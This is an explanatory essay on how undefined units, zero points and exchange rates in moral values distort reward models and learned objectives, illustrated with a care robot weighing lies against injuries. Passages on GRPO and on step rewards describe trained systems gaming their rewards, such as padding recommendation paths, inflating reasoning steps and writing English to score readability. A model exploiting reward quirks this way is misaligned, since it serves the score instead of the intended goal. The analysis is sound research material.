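# Ill-defined scales for moral values and the errors they cause in learned objectives

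## What it means for a value to have a scale

Developers often teach an AI system what to pursue by collecting human judgements, because nobody knows how to write "act well" as a formula. These judgements usually show which of two outcomes people think is better, but seldom by how much. A scale is a rule that turns "how much" into numbers, with an order, a unit, a zero point and a range. For many moral concepts, such as harm, fairness or suffering, nobody has fixed one.

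Suppose a care robot that lifts patients in and out of bed has learned that injuring someone is worse than lying to them. Frightened patients struggle, and when they do, the robot's grip sometimes injures them. False reassurances keep them calm, and ten such lies prevent one injury. The learned ranking does not determine whether the robot should lie, because that depends on how much worse an injury is than a lie. Ten lies are worse than one injury if an injury is as bad as five lies, but less bad if it is as bad as fifty. A robot that weighs the two harms against each other will act on some such number, whether or not anybody chose it.

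### Learned objectives and reward models

A learned objective is a function that developers infer from data about human judgements and train a system to maximise. Developers usually learn the objective because small errors in a hand-written goal can lead to bad results. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most ambitious version, in which the AI maximises an explicit utility function learned from human behaviour. A utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how much someone values that outcome.

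In practice the learned objective is often a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score each output of an AI system. Developers then use those scores to train another model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that developers typically build a reward model by taking a ready-made language model and replacing the part that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single number. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer that people preferred. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, the developers started from a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained it for one pass through their human preference pairs, and treated the resulting score as a proxy for the "quality" of an answer.

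The labels contain no scores, so something has to turn choices into numbers. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that people choose one option over the other. Writing r(A) for the reward of answer A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability that a person chooses A over B is 50%. The probability rises to 73% if A scores 1 higher than B, and to 88% if A scores 2 higher. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

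The formula uses only the gap between two rewards. Rewards of 3 and 1 predict the same 88% as rewards of 103 and 101, so a reward of zero does not mean "harmless" or "neutral". The unit comes from the formula's assumption of a fixed amount of randomness in people's choices, which makes a gap of one correspond to odds of about 2.7 to 1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves, for a closely related model, that if the randomness may differ from answer to answer, multiplying all the rewards and all the randomness by the same number leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The preference data then fix neither the zero point nor the unit. The paper adds two anchors, thresholds with set positions on the scale, to fix both, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for a thermometer. Researchers also dispute whether a Bradley-Terry gap measures how much better one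 answer is or only how reliably people pick it.

*ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition under which comparisons determine a set of rewards, up to a constant added to all of them. However the items are divided into two groups, each group must win at least one comparison against the other. In the robot's case, comparisons between lies and injuries may well fail this condition. Suppose graders always prefer the answer with the lie to the answer with the injury. A reward gap of 5 gives each of these choices a probability of 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. A wider gap always fits slightly better, so no finite gap fits best. The gap the network learns then depends on when training stopped and on what the network carried over from other comparisons.

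Scores also can't be safely compared across prompts, because people only compared answers to the same prompt. This problem comes up in ordinary engineering. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), which weighs better answers against longer waits, points out that it is unclear what subtracting a time penalty from a raw reward would mean. Its method first replaces each reward with the share of fresh answers to the same prompt that would score lower.

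### Kinds of scale

The worry about assigning numbers to things that can't be added together, as lengths can by laying them end to end, is much older than AI. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether anyone can measure human sensation. Its 19 members debated for seven years without reaching agreement. One held that any numerical law about the intensity of sensations was meaningless until somebody explained what adding sensations would mean.

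In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens argued that there are several kinds of measurement, and that we can tell them apart by asking which changes to the numbers leave a scale as useful as before. Three of these kinds matter for values.

| Scale | Changes that do no damage | Temperature example | What it is enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Cold, warm, hot, written as 1, 2, 3 or as 1, 2, 50 | Ranking options |
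| Interval | Multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding the same constant to each | Celsius and Fahrenheit | Comparing risky options; summing over people, if they share a unit |
| Ratio | Multiplying every number by the same positive constant | Kelvin | Saying "twice as bad" |

The change in the interval row is an affine transformation. Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal, meaning they represent the order of values and the size of the differences between them.

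Temperature shows why "twice" is the most demanding of these claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* uses the example of two objects at 30 and 60 degrees Celsius. The ratio is 2 in Celsius, but about 1.6 in Fahrenheit (86 and 140 degrees) and about 1.1 in kelvins. Only the Kelvin ratio is meaningful because, of the three scales, only Kelvin puts its zero at absolute zero rather than at a point chosen for convenience. Ratios between differences don't depend on which of these scales is used. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

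A ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose between actions that involve risk. For example, a robot might have to choose between telling a lie and telling the truth with a 10% chance of injury. If "nothing bad happens" has a value of 0, a lie −1 and an injury −5, telling the truth has an expected value of −0.5, so the robot should tell the truth. Changing the value of an injury to −50 keeps the three outcomes in the same order, but telling the truth now has an expected value of −5, so the robot should lie. A positive affine transformation of the values can never reverse the comparison, so an interval scale is enough.

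Luce and Suppes (1974), in *Theory of Measurement*, explain that measurement outside physics had stalled because nobody could find a way of physically combining amounts of utility, as one combines weights by putting them together in a pan. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern avoided this problem by inferring utilities from choices between gambles. If someone is indifferent between a lie being told for certain and a 2% chance of an injury, then on their scale the injury is fifty times as far below "nothing bad happens" as the lie is.

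Summing over people requires more than an interval scale for each person, because each scale has its own arbitrary unit. Say Ann gains 3 points if option X is chosen over option Y, and Ben loses 2. The total favours X. An interval scale permits doubling all of Ben's numbers, which changes nothing about Ben, but the total then favours Y. A sum makes sense only once something fixes the size of Ben's unit relative to Ann's. Their zero points need not match, as long as the same people exist whichever option is chosen. The same problem arises with two values inside one system. If dishonesty and injury have separate scales, adding them requires an exchange rate that sets how much of one counts as equal to one unit of the other.

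Answering "How many lies equal one injury?" requires slightly less than a ratio scale, because "nothing bad happens" serves as a baseline, and the ratio between two distances from a baseline stays the same under any affine transformation. Other concepts have no such obvious baseline. It is far from clear, for instance, what level of wellbeing is neither good nor bad for a person. Even with a baseline, "an injury is fifty times as bad as a lie" does not imply "fifty lies are as bad as an injury". The second claim follows only if the badness of lies adds up, so that the fiftieth lie is as bad as the first.

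Asking people for ratings does not necessarily produce a cardinal scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the same complaint about five-point ratings of AI answers, because an answer with one point is not in any meaningful sense a fifth as good as an answer with five. Stevens wrote that averages of ordinal numbers are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, yet often lead to useful results. Statisticians have also attacked Stevens's typology itself, most bluntly Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. They object to its use as a guide to data analysis and statistical software, and the examples with the robot and with Ann and Ben do not depend on that use.

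### Three senses of "ill-defined"

People who call the scale of a moral value ill-defined can mean quite different things by it.

People who call a value's scale ill-defined may mean that the scale is unknown. On this reading, people do consider injury some definite number of times worse than lying, but nobody has measured that number properly. Mistakes about it are ordinary measurement errors, and better data should reduce them.

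A scale may also be unchosen, meaning that several scales fit what people mean by the word and nobody has picked one. Harm is a likely example. One could count the people hurt or the years of healthy life they lose. Ten broken wrists are ten times as bad as one case of permanent paralysis on the first count, but much less bad on the second. Somebody has to decide which count to use, and more data about the injuries will not settle it. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is also a convention, but a harmless one, because an affine transformation converts one to the other. The number of people hurt can't be converted to healthy years lost in this way, so the choice between those two measures changes what a system does.

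Finally, a value may have no scale. Michell (1997) holds that an attribute is measurable only if it has quantitative structure, meaning that its magnitudes stand in ratios to one another, as lengths do. If the badness of lying and of injuring lacks this structure, an exchange rate between them gives no information about either. Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit can measure both. Stevens, by contrast, counted any assignment of numbers by a consistent rule as measurement of some sort. A reward model always applies a consistent rule, so by Stevens's definition it automatically measures something, but on Michell's view one would first have to show that there is a quantity to measure.

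The proposals for where a scale should come from correspond to these readings. Those who think that choices already reveal the scale treat it as unknown only until someone fits a model to enough choices. Those who would ask people "how much?" also take it to be unknown, but doubt that choices alone reveal it. Normalisation, which rescales several sets of numbers by a fixed rule so that one can add them, is meant for an unchosen scale. Those who think some values share no scale take it to be absent and look for ways to decide without one. Those who think rankings are enough hold that a system can do without magnitudes on any of the three readings.

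It can be hard to tell from data which reading is right. A person who says "ten lies" on Monday and "forty" on Thursday may be giving noisy reports of a fixed magnitude, may be switching between two notions of harm, or may have no magnitude to report.

### How alignment research defines the values it measures

Researchers who build learned objectives mostly do not say what they mean by values, let alone which of these situations they think they are in. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review led from Google Research, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four heavily cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them and kept the 94 that treat human values as a central concern. Two annotators read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it.

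The review found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe their concept of values. Yet 90% treat values as measurable, which the review takes to mean that one can record them as data with negligible loss of precision. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, and 87% use some form of utility maximisation.

The 79% figure is less reliable because the annotators agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, with a kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed 89% of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable. Other researchers share the complaint behind the 79%, though. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues observe that computer scientists often use the phrase "value alignment" imprecisely, and they review 172 articles to suggest a more precise definition. The 87% partly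 reflects the choice of starting papers, since training on human feedback involves maximising a reward by design, and Smart and colleagues say the figure is not surprising. Smart and colleagues also considered grading the papers on a scale with several points, but decided against it because they were worried about calibrating it.

None of the review's thirteen questions covers whether a paper states a unit or a zero point, so there is no count of how many do. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how a scale is introduced without anyone stating one. Researchers find "human values" too imprecise to work with and substitute preferences. They then rely on theorems, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, that a utility function can represent any preferences that obey certain axioms of rationality. One of those axioms, completeness, requires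 that for any two outcomes, a person ranks one above the other or is indifferent between them. If someone cannot say how a lie compares with a small risk of injury, their preferences violate this axiom and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not guarantee a utility function, but a reward model will still give both outcomes a number.

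## How an undefined scale produces wrong trade-offs

Many arbitrary parts of a reward model's scores are harmless. To find the harmful ones, one can alter a scale in a particular way and check whether this changes the system's best policy (a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation).

### Changes that do no harm

Suppose a system makes a single choice for each prompt and picks a policy solely by its expected reward. As with the robot's gamble, a positive affine transformation of all the rewards can change the unit and zero point of the whole objective, but not which policy has the highest expected reward.

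The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing which model scores best. A language model doesn't choose its prompts, so adding 50 to the reward of every answer to a cookery question raises every possible model's score by the same amount. This is fortunate, because comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine these constants.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no other changes are safe in general. Writing x for a prompt and y for an answer, two rewards rank all possible language models in the same order if and only if

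r₁(x, y) = a·r₂(x, y) + b(x)

The term b(x) may vary with the prompt, but a is the same positive number for every prompt. Doubling the unit for cooking questions alone can reverse the ranking of two models if one is better at cooking and the other at medicine.

Separate units for each prompt matter because improving a model's answer to one prompt can worsen its answer to another. If a model could give the best possible answer to every prompt, the units would be harmless, because stretching the scale for one prompt doesn't change which answer to it is best. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples while training a model by direct preference optimisation, which fits a language model to preference pairs without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts it was higher than at the start. Training traded performance on some prompts for performance on others,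 at rates that depended on the units.

### A separate unit for each value

Suppose developers train two reward models, A and B, for the care robot. Each model adds an honesty score to a safety score.

| Outcome | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0 |
| Evasive answer | −1 | −10 |
| Lie | −2 | −20 |
| Patient unhurt | 0 | 0 |
| Bruise | −5 | −5 |
| Fracture | −50 | −50 |

A and B rank outcomes the same way within honesty and within safety. They also rank gambles within honesty the same way, because B's honesty scores are ten times A's. A frightened patient will struggle and get a bruise if the robot tells the truth, but will stay still if it lies. Under A, telling the truth loses 5 points and lying loses 2, so the robot lies. Under B, lying loses 20 points, so the robot tells the truth.

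More data comparing lies with evasions, or bruises with fractures, could not show which of the two is right. Only judgements that compare honesty with safety are relevant. The size of the error also doesn't reliably predict the harm. The robot's choice changes when the penalty for a lie reaches 5, so in this case penalties of 6 and 600 lead to the same behaviour, while penalties of 4 and 6 lead to opposite behaviour.

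Something similar happens in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method in which a model answers each prompt several times. Training then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. When there are several rewards, the standard version adds them up before this step. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that the reward with the larger spread then dominates. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations with the training signal are about 0.20 and 0.98.

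Ichihara and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, adding a score for accuracy to one for readability. With a Llama model as the starting point, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. An AI judge preferred the trained model to the untrained one only 35.6% of the time, but this rose to 68.8% when the researchers divided each score by its own standard deviation before adding. With two other starting models, ordinary GRPO still beat the untrained model, though by less than the modified version did. The modified version also sets a trade-off, treating one standard deviation of readability as equal to one of accuracy, which happened to work better here.

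Developers might prefer to learn honesty, safety and helpfulness as separate rewards from people's overall comparisons, and then set the weights by hand. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves, within its model of how people compare, that comparisons can determine two separate rewards but not which is which. Under the same model, with three or more objectives, infinitely many different sets of rewards fit the comparisons equally well, so a developer who increases the weight on "honesty" may be increasing the weight on a mixture of objectives.

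### A separate unit for each prompt

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which is harmless because the average is a constant for each prompt. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which puts each prompt's rewards in a different unit. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the effect of this division when an automatic checker marks each answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). With large groups, training then maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the average of p. A small gain in p therefore gets a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time.

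On a dataset of 215,608 maths problems, the division raised the share of the objective's weight on extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. This is not necessarily bad. In a controlled run by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while the version without the division stalled. But the division changes what the model is trained to maximise, even if developers see it as a routine step. If some prompts raise questions of honesty and others questions of safety, it also changes how much weight honesty gets relative to safety.

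*GDPO* (2026) describes a related loss of information. Suppose a prompt has two answers scored on two criteria, and the first answer meets neither. Adding the rewards and then normalising the total gives training signals of −0.71 and +0.71, whether the second answer meets one criterion or both. Normalising each reward before adding them gives −1.41 and +1.41 when the second answer meets both, so the larger improvement gets the stronger signal.

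The effect on results can be small. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports results for a billion-parameter model trained on school maths problems for 80 steps. A variant that omitted both the division and a correction for answer length scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for the standard method. Differences of that size also appeared between runs that varied only in random seed. But every variant was still improving after 80 steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about the results of longer training.

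### The unit when training penalises change

The unit of the whole objective was harmless above only because the system weighed nothing else. In practice developers often penalise a model for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the answers have shifted. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, sets out the form of the best policy:

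probability of y given x ∝ (reference probability of y given x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels, but changing the unit of reward changes the trained model. If the reference model gives two answers equally often, their rewards are one unit apart, and β = 1, then the trained model gives the better answer e times as often as the other, or 73% of the times it gives either. Doubling every reward raises the ratio to e², or 88%. Halving β would have the same effect, since only r/β enters the formula.

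These percentages also appeared with the Bradley-Terry model because, with β = 1 and two answers that were equally likely before training, the trained model gives each answer as often as graders chose it. With β = 0.1, if 73% of graders chose an answer, the model gives it 99.995% of the time.

The unit can matter even more for answers that the reference model rarely gives. If an answer has a reference probability of 1% and scores 4 higher than the alternative, the trained model gives it about 36% of the time. Doubling the unit raises this to 97%.

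The unit of a Bradley-Terry scale comes from the assumed randomness in people's choices. Graders who hold the same values just as strongly but make fewer mistakes therefore produce larger learned gaps between options. At a fixed β, a model trained on their choices moves further from its reference.

Developers can remove this dependence by fixing a limit on the model's divergence and letting β adjust to meet it. Kallus shows that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number then has no effect, because β changes in proportion. However, the limit applies to the average divergence over prompts, so if different prompts have rewards in different units, those units still determine how the divergence is distributed among the prompts.

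Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current one, which can also act like a change of unit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that solving the penalised problem k times in this way gives the same answer as solving it once with β/k, which amounts to multiplying the unit by k. In the paper's experiments, the two methods reached similar scores from the reward model, but resetting the reference model gave a significantly higher true reward. The formula describes where training would end, but the result of real training also depends on the path it takes.

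### The zero point when numbers or durations vary

Adding a constant c to the reward for each step of a task adds c·T to the total over T steps. If every option takes the same number of steps, their ranking stays the same. If the system can influence T, a positive c gives it an incentive to prolong the task, and a negative c gives it an incentive to stop early. Suppose the care robot gets a small reward for each minute of conversation with a patient. Lowering that reward by a constant never changes which of two ten-minute conversations scores higher, but it can make the robot cut conversations short instead of prolonging them.

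*DERAIL* (2020) includes a minimal test of this. An agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. If every step earns +1, it should keep moving, and if every step earns −1, it should end the episode. Many programs for imitating experts learn rewards whose sign depends on the method rather than the task, so they favour either continuing or ending the episode whatever the task.

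*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested one such imitation method and found that all-positive rewards made every episode run to the time limit, and the agent never learned the task. All-negative rewards worked well when finishing the task was the only way to end an episode, but when there were other ways, the agent sometimes took them. Some designers choose the sign deliberately. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses negative rewards for a landing task, where ending the episode usually means success. It uses positive rewards for two tasks of fixed length, where it calls the choice arbitrary.

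The problem persists in newer systems. In *ProRL*, Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a recommender to lead users step by step towards a target item, for example from science fiction to comedy. The average reward per step was positive, and within a few hundred training steps the system was producing nearly identical paths of the maximum length, ten items. Subtracting the average reward from each step removed the incentive to add items and gave better paths. Hou and colleagues accept that the best paths may well be long, but the system could earn reward so easily by adding items that it never learned which ones to add.

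Dividing by the number of steps doesn't solve the problem. Some developers reward language models for each step of their reasoning. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models wrote more and more steps under two such schemes, but ended up writing only one under a scheme that divided by the step count. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports the same collapse into one very long step when the subtracted baseline penalised answers with more steps.

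In population ethics, options can differ in how many people exist. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 5, and we could create an eleventh with a welfare of 1. Total welfare would rise from 50 to 51, so someone who maximises the total should create this person. Now move the zero point up by 2, so that everyone's number falls by 2. Nobody's life has changed, and every comparison between options with the same ten people comes out as before. But creating the eleventh person now lowers the total from 30 to 29, so it looks like a mistake. The answer depends on whether a life at that low level is good for the person living it, which is what the zero point is supposed to represent.

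Maximising average welfare does not depend on where the scale sets zero, since the average falls by 0.36 on either scale. But it implies that adding a person with below-average welfare makes things worse, however good that person's life is.

### Which differences data can reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines in general which rewards a learner can't tell apart even with unlimited data. It treats a data source as a function from the true reward to what the learner observes, so two rewards are indistinguishable if they produce the same observations. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the indistinguishable rewards lead to the same result.

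Much of the harmless ambiguity is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. Give each state s of the world a number Φ(s), and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a discount factor, slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count less. The system gives back on leaving a state whatever it gained on entering it, so the total reward changes by the same amount for all routes from the same start. Adding a constant to the reward for each prompt is the one-step case. The cancellation requires Φ to be zero wherever an episode ends. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that cutting episodes off where Φ is not zero leaves an uncancelled term that can change the best policy.

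The table gives the main results of Skalse and colleagues for situations that can arise. "Noisy" means people make mistakes at a known rate, following the Bradley-Terry model.

| Data | What stays undetermined | Enough for the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of optimal behaviour | Everything except which actions are best | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state | Yes |
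| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Nothing | Yes |
| Choices between gambles over complete histories | The same shaping, and the unit | Yes |
| Error-free rankings of stretches of any length | The unit at least; in some environments, everything but the order and the zero | Not when outcomes are uncertain |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones if the mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry pattern exactly and each comparison is seen many times. In that pattern, the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the gap, whereas an error-free ranking contains only the order. Comparing stretches of different lengths, including an empty one, also fixes the zero point, because it amounts to asking whether something is better than nothing.

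The "yes" answers hold only while the environment stays the same. Demonstrations can fix the average reward of an action without fixing the reward of each possible outcome. Suppose a robot injures patients in 10% of lifts, and the learned average reward for lifting is −1. An injury might be worth −10 and a safe lift 0, or every lift might be worth −1. In a ward where half of all lifts cause an injury, the average is −5 on the first reading and still −1 on the second. If leaving the patient in bed is worth −3, the robot should leave the patient there on the first reading and lift on the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from such data can be essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently.

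*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends these results to continuous environments, proving that behaviour leaves potential shaping undetermined there too. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that noisy behaviour is still enough to recover the difference in value between two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same.

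*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, a positive multiplier, and how an action's reward is divided among its outcomes. We therefore can't judge a learned reward by how close its numbers are to the true ones. Multiplying a reward by a million greatly changes its numbers without changing how it ranks policies. Reversing the sign of a very small reward reverses every ranking, even though the numbers barely change. Skalse and Abate therefore remove the differences that don't affect rankings, rescale both rewards to a standard size, and then measure the distance between them. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward loses little value as measured by the other.

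When the data fit several rewards and choosing the wrong one could cause harm, most methods pick one arbitrarily and treat it as the true reward, according to Lazzati and Metelli (2025) in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They propose instead choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit. Under the robot's two reward models, telling the truth loses at most 3 (if A is right) and lying loses up to 15 (if B is right), so the robot should tell the truth.

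This is more cautious, but it also needs a scale. Dividing all of B's numbers by ten changes none of B's own recommendations, but lying then loses only 1.5 if B is right, so the robot should lie. Lazzati and Metelli restrict every reward to between 0 and 1, and such a convention can determine what the robot does.

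## The view that choices already reveal the scale

The care robot's two reward models disagree about how bad a lie is compared with a fracture. Some people think nobody needs to be asked for a magnitude, or to set one by convention, because people's choices already determine it. One can infer a scale from which risks people accept, or from how consistently they prefer one option to another.

### Utilities from gambles

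With von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of inferring utilities from gambles, one question could show which of the two reward models is right, whereas no number of comparisons between lies and evasive answers could. If someone finds a lie exactly as bad as a 4% chance of a fracture, A is right, because it scores a lie at −2 and a fracture at −50. If the figure is 40%, B is right, because it scores them at −20 and −50.

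The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with holidays. Say you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. You are also indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then

u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4

If we instead give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. We can set the numbers at the two ends freely, but your choices then fix every number in between.

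This calculation assumes that people value a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if this were true:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
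- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays true when we replace each with a gamble that gives it with the same probability and some third outcome otherwise.

The robot's case shows roughly how the proof works. Suppose a person finds a lie as bad as a 4% chance of a fracture, and a bruise as bad as a 10% chance. Continuity guarantees that these percentages exist. Suppose also that a plan leads to a lie half the time and a bruise half the time. Independence lets us replace each outcome with its equivalent risk, so the plan is as bad as a 7% chance of a fracture. This step also assumes that people care about the overall probabilities and not about how many stages a gamble has. Every plan reduces to a single risk of a fracture in this way, and the person should prefer the plan with the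 lowest risk. That is the same as maximising expected utility with a lie at −4, a bruise at −10 and a fracture at −100, even if the person has none of these numbers in mind.

### Do people satisfy the axioms?

The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money and gain nothing. Someone who will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to swap C for A has A again but less money.

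Continuity looks doubtful when one outcome is terrible. Many people say they would not accept any risk of death for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite the tiny risk of being hit by a car. So what people say about never trading off a value may be a poor guide to what they do.

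Independence has a famous counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais introduced in 1953. In one version there are 100 lottery tickets. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 tickets that pay $2,500, with nothing on all the others. Many now take the $2,500 tickets. But the second choice is just the first with 66 tickets changed from $2,400 to nothing in both options. If $0 has a utility of 0, the two choices require

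0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) and 0.34 × u($2,400) < 0.33 × u($2,500)

No utilities are consistent with both preferences. Many people find these preferences reasonable, because in the first choice they could have had money for certain. Someone might similarly attach special importance to being certain that no patient gets hurt. The exchange rate we infer between lies and fractures would then depend on which gambles we asked about.

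Completeness is the most troublesome axiom for moral values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a person should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Some economists avoid the problem by defining preferences as dispositions to choose, since a person who has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, and a person may not have formed that judgement. Many of them require only that people could fill the gaps in their preferences without breaking the other axioms. This requirement is more plausible, but different ways of filling the gaps give different exchange rates.

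Even perfectly consistent choices leave some doubt about what the numbers measure. Two people might otherwise agree about how bad lies and fractures are, but one is so averse to risking a fracture that she equates a lie with a 1% risk of one, while the other equates it with a 4% risk. On her scale a fracture is 100 times as bad as a lie, rather than 25 times. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expected value it is legitimate to calculate. Utility in this sense may be exactly what a robot needs for choosing between risky actions, but it is less clear that it measures how many certain lies are as bad as one certain fracture.

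### Pricing everything in one unit

The forum post *Why you can add moral value* applies a similar method to everything that anyone values. It uses an imaginary box, A, as the "unit object" and defines the value of anything else as the number of A boxes someone would trade for it.

In the post's example, a gift is worth more than four boxes but less than five. Adding a chance of a fifth box narrows this down. The gift is better than four boxes plus a 50% chance of a fifth but worse than four plus a 60% chance, so it is worth between 4.5 and 4.6 boxes. Continuing in this way gives 4.56. The post concludes that if a package is worth exactly three boxes, the gift and the package together are worth 7.56, and that moral value in general is additive.

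The four axioms don't imply additivity. Someone who prefers one box for certain to a 50% chance of two violates none of them, yet values two boxes at less than twice the value of one. The post gets additivity from a further condition, that having one object doesn't change the value of another. It accepts that fries and ketchup fail this condition, because ketchup is worth more to someone who has fries. But the A boxes must also meet the condition, or the fifth box might be worth less than the first and "4.56 boxes" would not be a fixed amount. The post therefore assumes additivity in building its scale, so it can't use the scale to prove additivity.

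Many moral values plausibly fail the condition. The tenth lie to a patient might be worse than the first because it destroys the patient's remaining trust, or less bad because the patient no longer believes the robot. The post treats the experiences of different people as separate objects whose values add up. Someone who cares about equality would disagree, because they think the value of making one person happier depends on how happy everyone else is.

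The method also needs an answer to every trade-off question. A person may be sure that four boxes are too few and five are too many, but have no opinion about anything between 4.3 and 4.8. Asking for more decimal places will then produce guesses, and a system that learns from the answers cannot distinguish those guesses from real judgements.

The post does allow some things, which it calls "priceless", to be worth more than any number of A boxes. They get their own unit, with further units above and below. The value of an option then becomes a list of numbers, and the highest unit on which two options differ decides between them. This drops the continuity axiom, so a reward model, which outputs a single number, can't represent such values in general. They would also have the strange result that, if injuries were measured in a higher unit than lies, the robot should tell a million lies to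 reduce the risk of an injury by one in a billion.

In the post's closing example, one AI treats dogs as twice as important as cats, and another treats them as only 1.0001 times as important. Both would save one dog over one cat. Given a choice between two dogs and three cats, the first would save the dogs and the second the cats. Choices like this would therefore reveal which of these weights an AI, or a person, has. But both weights are consistent, so the method can only recover a scale from someone who already has one.

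### Strength from how often an option wins

People who label data for reward models rarely compare gambles and usually pick the better of two answers. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains that information about the proportions between rewards then has to come from the noise in people's choices.

In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to use this noise. On his account, an option makes a slightly different impression each time someone considers it, and the person picks whichever option makes the stronger impression. The worse of two options will often win by chance if they are close in value, but rarely if they are far apart. The win rate therefore shows how far apart they are, in units of the noise.

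Thurstone assumed that impressions vary according to a bell curve. The Bradley-Terry model uses a curve with a slightly different shape. If p is the probability that people choose A over B, rearranging its formula gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

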